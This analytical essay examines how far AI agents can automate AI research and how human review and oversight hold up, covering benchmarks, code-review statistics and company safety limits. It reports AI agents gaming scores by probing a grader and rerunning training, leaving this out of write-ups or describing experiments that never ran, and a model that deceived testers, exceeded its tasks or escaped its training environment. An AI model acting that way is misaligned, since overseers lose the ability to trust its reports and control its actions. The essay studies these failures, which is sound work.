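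Anthropic's engineers were somewhere around level 3 in mid-2026, since they directed Claude and reviewed what it wrote.

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has a team at level 5. Nobody on the team reviews or even looks at the code that AI produces. The agents spend much of their effort showing that the software works, by writing tests, building simulations of the other systems it has to connect to, and running demonstrations. The people design this process and look for ways to help the agents work better and for convincing evidence that the product is robust. Some have more than 20 years of experience with systems that have to be very reliable.

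Shapiro borrowed the name from FANUC, whose dark factory he described as a place where people are "neither needed nor welcome". In fact, people designed, maintained and watched over FANUC's production system, so the real factory is more like StrongDM than Shapiro's description is.

Willison found what the team had built in a few months very convincing, but a few months may be too short to tell. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) recounts how Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran a fully automated code factory for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to track down. Osmani's explanation is that code can keep passing its tests while becoming harder to change, and that nobody notices because nobody understands the code any more.

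These are two anecdotes about different teams and products, so they can't settle whether unread code is safe. StrongDM's extensive testing might prevent the kind of failure Horthy had, or might only delay it. The problem resembles the one Bainbridge saw in automated process plants, where the person called in to deal with a fault no longer knew the process well enough.

Osmani would leave a job to agents only if checking the result takes little effort, happens often and is hard to fake. Horthy gives an agent one such job. Every night it looks for one particular kind of bad coding habit, fixes it and submits a small change for the team to read in the morning. Like the lathes at Fabco-Air, the agent runs overnight on a job that people have defined in advance, and little is lost if it fails.

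When a mistake would be expensive, as in a billing system, Osmani wants people to choose the approach before the agents start, check the evidence afterwards, approve the change and take responsibility if it goes wrong. Reading a 200-line plan beforehand is much quicker than working out the same decisions from 2,000 lines of finished code.

A research lab could copy some of this, but its code is harder to check by results alone because experiments, unlike invoices in a billing system, have no known correct answer to compare with. A bug that makes a new training method look better can therefore pass every test the team wrote.

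## Can AI carry a research project from idea to result?

In a research project, somebody has to write good code and run experiments well, but also decide what to try next, when to give up on an idea and when the results are good enough. Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems a research question and a budget and let them do most of the work. AI agents easily beat two human researchers in one of these tests but produced little of value in others.

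### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, measures whether a model can invent a machine learning method as good as one that people recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) give the first results in a summary, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a model after its main training.

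Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). People set the goal of beating a strong existing method and chose how to measure success. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the training, analyze the results and decide when to stop. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and they had no internet access to look it up.

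Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training significantly slower. Comparing methods after the same number of training steps favors a slower method, because it gets more time to train. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of real time and counted only the parts of Sol's method within the task's scope. By this measure, the method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods.

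Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement. Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so scores differ between runs even when nothing has changed, and the best of several runs looks better than a typical one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method doesn't improve performance.

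The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out, so a person has to check everything such agents report.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, which should have made the task much easier, but they still fell short of the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative experiments. The older Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

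Fable 5.1 had an idea that was known to work but abandoned it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. A failed experiment can mean that the idea is bad, the code has a bug or a setting is wrong.

So far InnovationEval has used only one human paper, and another might give quite different results. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because it succeeded and many human attempts at new training methods never become papers. A score of 15% doesn't mean that a model can do 15% of a researcher's job. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

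### Supervising a stronger model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a much more successful experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this with today's models, researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to make the stronger model much better than the weak one.

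The score is called the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and a student trained on correct labels would get 80%. A student trained on the teacher's labels that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing. Each worked separately, but they shared code and posted their findings on a forum. They decided how to organize the work themselves, which produced better results in early trials than a fixed sequence of steps.

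People chose the problem, built the datasets and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When the researchers left out these directions, the agents clustered around a few ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

The comparison with the two researchers is somewhat uneven. The agents could start from the researchers' code, and their 800 hours are about seven times what two people work in seven eight-hour days. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some used this to cheat, changing one answer at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points for training and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the test hard to cheat on but hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

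The best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, so cheating doesn't explain all of the results. Another method worked in mathematics but failed in coding.

The main disappointment was a test on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. One of the top methods raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they used the larger model's own judgments badly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of particular models and datasets.

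A later experiment by Anthropic got better results on larger models. Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had experimented on. Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers, but they had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their proposals, so the comparison is weak evidence about who is the better researcher.

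In the same project, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained in the usual way, closed 72%. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can do part of the work of building a more capable one.

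But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also mostly refined known methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

### Getting a paper past reviewers

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, was an earlier attempt to automate a whole project, including the paper at the end. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, explain how it works:

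1. It proposes research ideas and drops any that look too similar to existing work.
2. It writes code for several versions of an experiment, runs them, repairs some of the broken ones and builds on the most promising. No single experiment can run for more than an hour.
3. It writes the paper, with graphs and citations.
4. An automated reviewer judges the result.

The version that Lu and colleagues tested used older models, including OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code. They gave it the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that should have worked but didn't. They submitted three papers with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

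One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short of the threshold.

Acceptance at the workshop was a low bar, since it took 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three average submissions would be accepted, but only one of The AI Scientist's three was. The team also reviewed the papers itself and judged that none was good enough for the main conference. It found that the system's work had faults such as underdeveloped ideas, wrongly implemented methods and inaccurate citations.

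People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising results at each stage. Lu and colleagues say this only saved money, because the system would otherwise have produced the same three papers along with many others. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find those three among the rest.

### Asking the original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a much higher standard. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The original authors then graded the agents' papers, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

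Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate allowance for chips. The agents did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of their own false statements, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report. But the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the original authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats to their papers when they should have changed the research.

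They also managed their budgets badly. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again, R&D World reports. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its money in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 hours or so.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's leaders acknowledge in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced their choices. They released the reviews so that others can judge.

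虎嗅网 reports that some outside experts think software with stricter controls would have prevented part of the trouble. That seems plausible for the wasted time and money, since a program can easily stop an agent from finishing early. It is less clear how a program would get an agent to come up with a better idea after a failed experiment. More computing power probably wouldn't have helped, because the Opus agents left much of their budget unused. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate test of complete projects, also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

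### Newer models

The models in most of these tests are no longer the best available. One of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, did very well on the test in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates research judgment from coding skill. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

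Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard. On average, Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, so a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

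By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. The newest models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, and have improved less at going beyond it.

TasteVal also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a project. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models and deliberately used tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check.

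AI models have done worse in recent tests with more open tasks. In November 2026, five models tried 25 machine learning research challenges, with 12 hours for each and access to H100 chips. They had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

In another test, Into the Unknown, nine AI agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers they submitted met all of the experts' requirements, and 114 failed a check on research integrity. Several agents described experiments that had never taken place. GPT-6 Astra did best. These results come only from Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news article, so some details may be wrong.

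### Why the results differ so much

The agents did best when a computer could score each attempt and each attempt was quick. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one round of training took less than two hours, after which the agents got a reliable score. An agent can then try many ideas and keep what works, so it doesn't need to know in advance which idea is best. Wen and colleagues question whether such problems require research taste or just a wide enough variety of ideas.

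| Test | How agents could tell whether an attempt worked | Resources | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A score after each attempt | 800 agent-hours, $18,000 | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people |
| TasteVal | A score after each experiment | 40 hours on one chip | Less than half the computing that the best experts needed |
| InnovationEval | A score that varied by chance between runs | 3,000 GPU-hours | 15% of the human method's gain |
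| The AI Scientist | Test results and ratings by other AI models | Up to one hour per experiment | One of three papers above a workshop's threshold |
| Shadow evaluations | Their own judgment and AI reviewers | Six days, $3,000 plus chips | 2 out of 6 |

InnovationEval shows that a score isn't enough when results are noisy. Suppose identical runs of a method give scores with a standard deviation of σ, and a new method has a true gain of δ. A common rule of thumb is to trust a gain only if it is at least twice its standard error. That takes about 8(σ/δ)² runs of each method.

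If the gain is three times the standard deviation, one run of each method is enough. If the gain is only half the standard deviation, the researcher needs 32 runs of each, or 64 altogether. At two hours a run, that is 128 hours of computing, which nine agents with a chip each could finish within a day. If a run took 50 GPU-hours, however, testing this single idea would take 3,200 GPU-hours, more than the entire InnovationEval budget. (The 50 hours is an assumption, chosen to show the scale of the problem.)

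An agent that can't run enough experiments has to judge from weak evidence whether an idea deserves more effort. It may drop a good idea too early, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO, or keep a useless one because of a lucky run. Wen and colleagues had the same problem when they moved to a production model and couldn't tell a half-point gain from chance.

The open projects were harder still, because the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. In the shadow evaluations, a small artificial dataset gave quick results that were of little use for answering the original question. An agent can spend days improving a score without noticing that it doesn't measure what the project is meant to find out.

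The human baselines also varied. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents had to beat a week's work by two people. InnovationEval compared agents with a published method, and the shadow evaluations compared them with papers that had taken months. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from the different baselines, and better models may close part of the gap without any change in how research works.

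Automatic checking was one of the conditions that made factory tasks easy to automate, and it seems to matter just as much in AI research. Unlike factory tools, though, AI agents may try to game the checks. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Even when agents don't cheat, passing a check doesn't guarantee that their work is good enough to use. METR's *Notes* mention a March 2026 study of AI agents' bug fixes that had passed automatic tests, roughly half of which the software's maintainers would have rejected.

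### AI-led research already in use

Companies have begun to use AI agents for real research, mostly on tasks where they can score the results. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. The word "helped" leaves open how much of the work people did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a long safety report on these models, doesn't mention Sol's contribution. The report puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

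新浪网's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) reports that Amazon's book recommendation team put an automatic research loop into production in early 2026. The loop began with a 630-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model changes the training code and runs an experiment, and the program keeps the change if the result improves.

The earlier system AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to search for better algorithms. It has improved results on several mathematical and computing tasks, all of which a computer could score. AI agents have also beaten a human baseline in the NanoGPT Speedrun training contest. Agents are especially well suited to making existing systems faster or cheaper, because anyone can measure whether the new version runs faster and still gives the right answers.

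## Who chooses the problems, checks the results and approves the next model?

In almost all of these projects, people chose the question and judged the results, and OpenAI still has people approve new models. Choosing questions and approving models take little time, so a lab could automate nearly all of its working hours and still depend on people for both. But the amount of checking grows as machines produce more results.

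### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested its models' research judgment against decisions its own researchers had made. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments where the researcher had taken the session in an unproductive direction before it got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea.

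Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude has probably improved, but it's hard to tell by how much, because with only 129 moments, the 95% range for Mythos Preview's figure is roughly 56% to 72%.

These figures come from moments that Anthropic deliberately picked because the researcher had chosen badly. An equally good colleague would often have done better at those moments too, so the figures don't mean that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

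Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision were either a detour or a strong move, a model that scored 64% on detours and 20% on strong moves would win most decisions only if more than two-thirds were detours, and skilled researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. Most real decisions fall somewhere in between, though, and the 20% covers several models, so the best one may do better.

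The judge is another weakness. It was told where the researcher's step had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so it was comparing a known failure with an untested plan. A Claude judge may also favor Claude's way of reasoning. It rarely chose Claude's suggestion over the researcher's strong moves, which is some evidence against that bias, although hindsight favored the researcher in those cases. The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same moments.

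These decisions were also small. A bad next step in debugging wastes an afternoon, and the researcher soon finds out. A company that picks the wrong research direction may not find out for a year, and it never learns what the alternative would have produced. That makes judgment about research directions hard to test and probably hard to train.

Anthropic argues that the larger kind may matter less than people think, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. By this argument, an AI system with mediocre taste could still make a lot of progress. But Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

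### Who decides what in ordinary coding

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined everyday decisions in a much larger data set, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

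On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, and about sixteen when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The 70% doesn't measure what Claude is able to decide. Someone who wants an app for tracking household bills has to ask for one, however good the model is. An AI lab's position differs slightly because its broad goal, a more capable model, is easy to state. Many of its planning decisions are about how to reach that goal, and a machine could in principle make them without knowing what a particular person wants.

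The study also found that people's knowledge still mattered. Claude rated how much each person seemed to know about the task. Sessions with novices ended in a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or better. When sessions ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. These comparisons account for the kind of work and its estimated value, but experts may still have given Claude better-chosen tasks.

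Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. If research works the same way, a lab may need the very best scientists less than it needs people who understand the problem, at least for steering agents through well-understood work. But most of these users weren't AI researchers, and the study left out sessions that ran without anyone at the keyboard. Those sessions are a substantial share of use, and people probably make the fewest decisions in them.

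### What researchers expected in 2024

Some researchers had expected a similar split between planning and execution two years earlier. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. All eight thought automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Six stressed that planning was extremely important to a project, although their descriptions suggested it took little time.

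The interviewees disagreed about speed. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a description in plain language, while another considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Agents can already do much of what the first two described, about three years ahead of their forecast. The interviewees were also unsure about performance engineering, which means making existing code run faster or use less memory. Claude has since become very good at one version of it.

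So the eight were roughly right about the order in which machines would take over tasks, but most expected it to take longer than it did. Eight people are too few to represent the whole field, but their record is a reason to take the order seriously and to be wary of anyone who is sure that the remaining tasks will take decades.

Two of them said that researchers may need to know an experiment's details to understand its results and think of the next one, a practical problem that has become more pressing. One said that doing good research on something new includes writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make along the way.

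### Work that looks finished

All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that someone has to check an unreliable AI's work, and that checking could take long enough to cancel the benefit of using it.

Suppose a person needs *d* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check an AI's version, which is right with probability *p*. If the checker catches every mistake and redoes the task by hand whenever the AI gets it wrong, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*d* hours on average. That saves time only if *c* is less than *pd*. For a ten-hour task, checking has to take less than eight hours if the AI is right 80% of the time, and less than three if it is right 30% of the time.

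For code with good tests, *c* may be a few minutes, but for a research result it can exceed the time the agent spent producing that result. An agent can write up an experiment in minutes, but a checker has to find out whether the code measured what the text describes, which runs are missing and whether the gain would appear again. The last check may need as much computing as the original experiment.

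When a colleague handed over clean code and a clear report, a quick read was often enough, because the colleague had usually spent time on the problem. AI systems produce clean code and clear reports whether or not the work is sound, as the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval illustrate. Reviewers therefore have to check well-presented work as closely as sloppy work.

### What happened to review when output doubled

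*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

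Some of that doubling may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, and estimated AI's contribution at between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't reaching the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Review changed a great deal as a result:

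| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The total number of pull requests tripled while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, so roughly nine times as many went through with no human review.

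Despite this, developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not noticeably more likely to need a quick fix afterwards. This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Horthy's unread code also seemed to work for about four months before it failed.

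An AI lab has more to lose from a missed mistake than a company selling business software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a flaw in research code can end up in a trained model. Developers may never find the flaw, and if they do, they may have to retrain the model to remove it.

### Can machines do the checking?

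The best argument for automating review is that human review was never very thorough. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs, and engineers whom the company describes as among the best in the world at building such systems had missed all of those. Catching a third of the mistakes that good engineers missed is much more valuable than catching a third of all mistakes. Boredom also doesn't make the automated reviewer less careful, and Anthropic can have it read every change.

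The other two-thirds would still have got through. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which matter because somebody has to deal with them.

Adding more AI reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. Suppose each misses two-thirds of the bugs. Five reviewers whose mistakes were independent would together miss about 13%, but five copies of one model might all miss the same bugs, and so still miss 67%. If that model also wrote the code, the reviewers might share the misunderstanding that caused the bug. A company's engineers have shared blind spots too, but they differ more from one another than copies of one model do.

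Nobody seems to know how large this problem is at the AI labs. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past incidents, many of which probably came from code people wrote, and gives no figure for bugs in Claude's own code. A reviewer from a different company might have different blind spots, although leading models learn from much of the same text. Better checking alone would not have saved the papers in the shadow evaluations, because the agents didn't properly fix the flaws AI reviewers had already found.

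Some researchers already rely on AI to check AI because they see no alternative. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, known as roon, described having to ask a second copy of the model to read the first copy's output, and said people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier.

The people left in charge may also become worse at the job, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't.

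They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question those responsible for perhaps ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain how the research worked, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has tried this at a frontier lab, and it would slow research down, which is partly the intention.

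### Needed, or kept?

Even if machines could check a model perfectly well, a company might still want a person to approve it.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and do things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

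People were needed here partly because the model had deceived its testers and so could not be trusted to judge its own safety. A different, more trustworthy model could have run the tests and compared the results with a pass mark. It is harder to imagine a model deciding how much deception was acceptable, or accepting the lost revenue on the company's behalf, unless people had first given it that authority.

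Stopping training affects the research loop more directly than shelving a model, which the company can still use internally. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's longer-term plans keep people involved by choice. In October 2025 it was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by that date "in tandem with our own researchers". *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role will include deciding what is worth doing. The Decoder points out that the change of plan could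 have technical or social reasons. If full autonomy proved harder than expected, OpenAI could have chosen to present the change as a matter of values.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists a later goal that is easier to interpret: "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". This suggests that OpenAI does not expect the loop to need people, since it would not have to look for ways to keep them if it did.

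Microsoft has written a similar preference into a draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code would preserve a person's power to stop a model, but that might be the person's only role.

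### Limits that several companies share

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to protect people's control over their own future. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

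OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A computer could calculate the score and detect without human help that a model had reached a threshold, but people would still have to judge the safeguards. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disputed the choice of measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), replying that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

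Existing law leaves gaps in human oversight of AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues find it vague about how much understanding is enough. They add that rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public don't cover the use of unreleased models for research. They also know of no published scheme that makes a company stop development if its staff can't show that they understand what they are building.

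### Would competition remove them?

Signing an approval takes almost no time, so even a company in a great hurry has little reason to abolish the signature. Understanding what is being signed takes hours, and a refusal delays the company by months. Competition will probably push companies to cut that review time and those delays before they drop the signature. At the company that He and colleagues studied, close human review became much rarer in less than a year, while half of all pull requests still got human approval without comment.

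AI companies' descriptions of their own progress show the same drift. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues object that neither step includes any check that people understand the work.

OpenAI's refusals are evidence on the other side, and the company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably did less harm to its competitive position. OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so it still had plenty to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be whether the company refused a model that had passed its evaluations but that nobody really understood, while a rival was ahead.

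OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). It overhauled the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so that provision may no longer apply, but the incentive behind it remains. Altman and Pachocki call the pressures of commercial and national competition "hard to escape".

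Companies will therefore probably keep people in a voluntary role while doing so takes little time or money, or while models misbehave often enough that approving them blindly would hurt the business. If models became reliable and human approval added weeks of delay, a single company would find it hard to keep requiring that approval for long. A rule that bound every leading developer would last longer if they could check one another's compliance. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

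## How much do a few human tasks and scarce computing power slow the loop?

If people still do 10% of the work in an AI lab, the lab might run several times faster than before, or barely faster. The speedup depends on whether anything can make up for the slow human part, and on whether there are enough chips to test all the new ideas.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Engineers use it for programs that they can only partly split among many processors:

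speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the work left to humans, as a share of the time the whole job used to take, and s is how many times faster the rest has become. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and people still have to do 10 days of it. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, that part takes 9 days. The project now takes 19 days, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

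| Human remainder | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Human work already takes up more than half of the 19-day project, so speeding up the AI further saves little time unless people also do less of the work.

Under the law, the 10 days of human work are fixed, but a lab can often reduce them. If two people can share the work, or if half of it turns out to be unnecessary, it takes 5 days. The project then takes 14 days and runs about 7 times faster. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped some steps by letting many more code changes through without human review. Other work is hard to split, such as a decision that requires one person to understand the whole project.

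Cheap AI labour can also partly replace human labour. A team that can run a hundred experiments for the old price of one may not need to think so hard about which one to run. Amdahl's law does not account for this, because it treats every step as a fixed requirement.

In other ways the law is too optimistic, because it assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Suppose ninety of a lab's hundred staff write code and the other ten, already at capacity, review it. AI then takes over all the coding. If nobody changes jobs, the lab finishes no more work than before, and unreviewed code piles up. If all ninety programmers become good reviewers, output could rise tenfold. In the first case, most of the staff would truthfully say that AI had transformed their work, so averaging their reports can greatly overstate the gain for the whole lab.

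### One weak step

Amdahl's law also counts only time, and a step done quickly but badly can ruin everything around it. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, multiplies the quality of all the steps together:

expected value = maximum value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

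Each q is the share of the product's value that survives that step. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one whose work always takes 5% off the value. With ten steps at 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its maximum value. If one step drops to 0.5, the product keeps only 32%.

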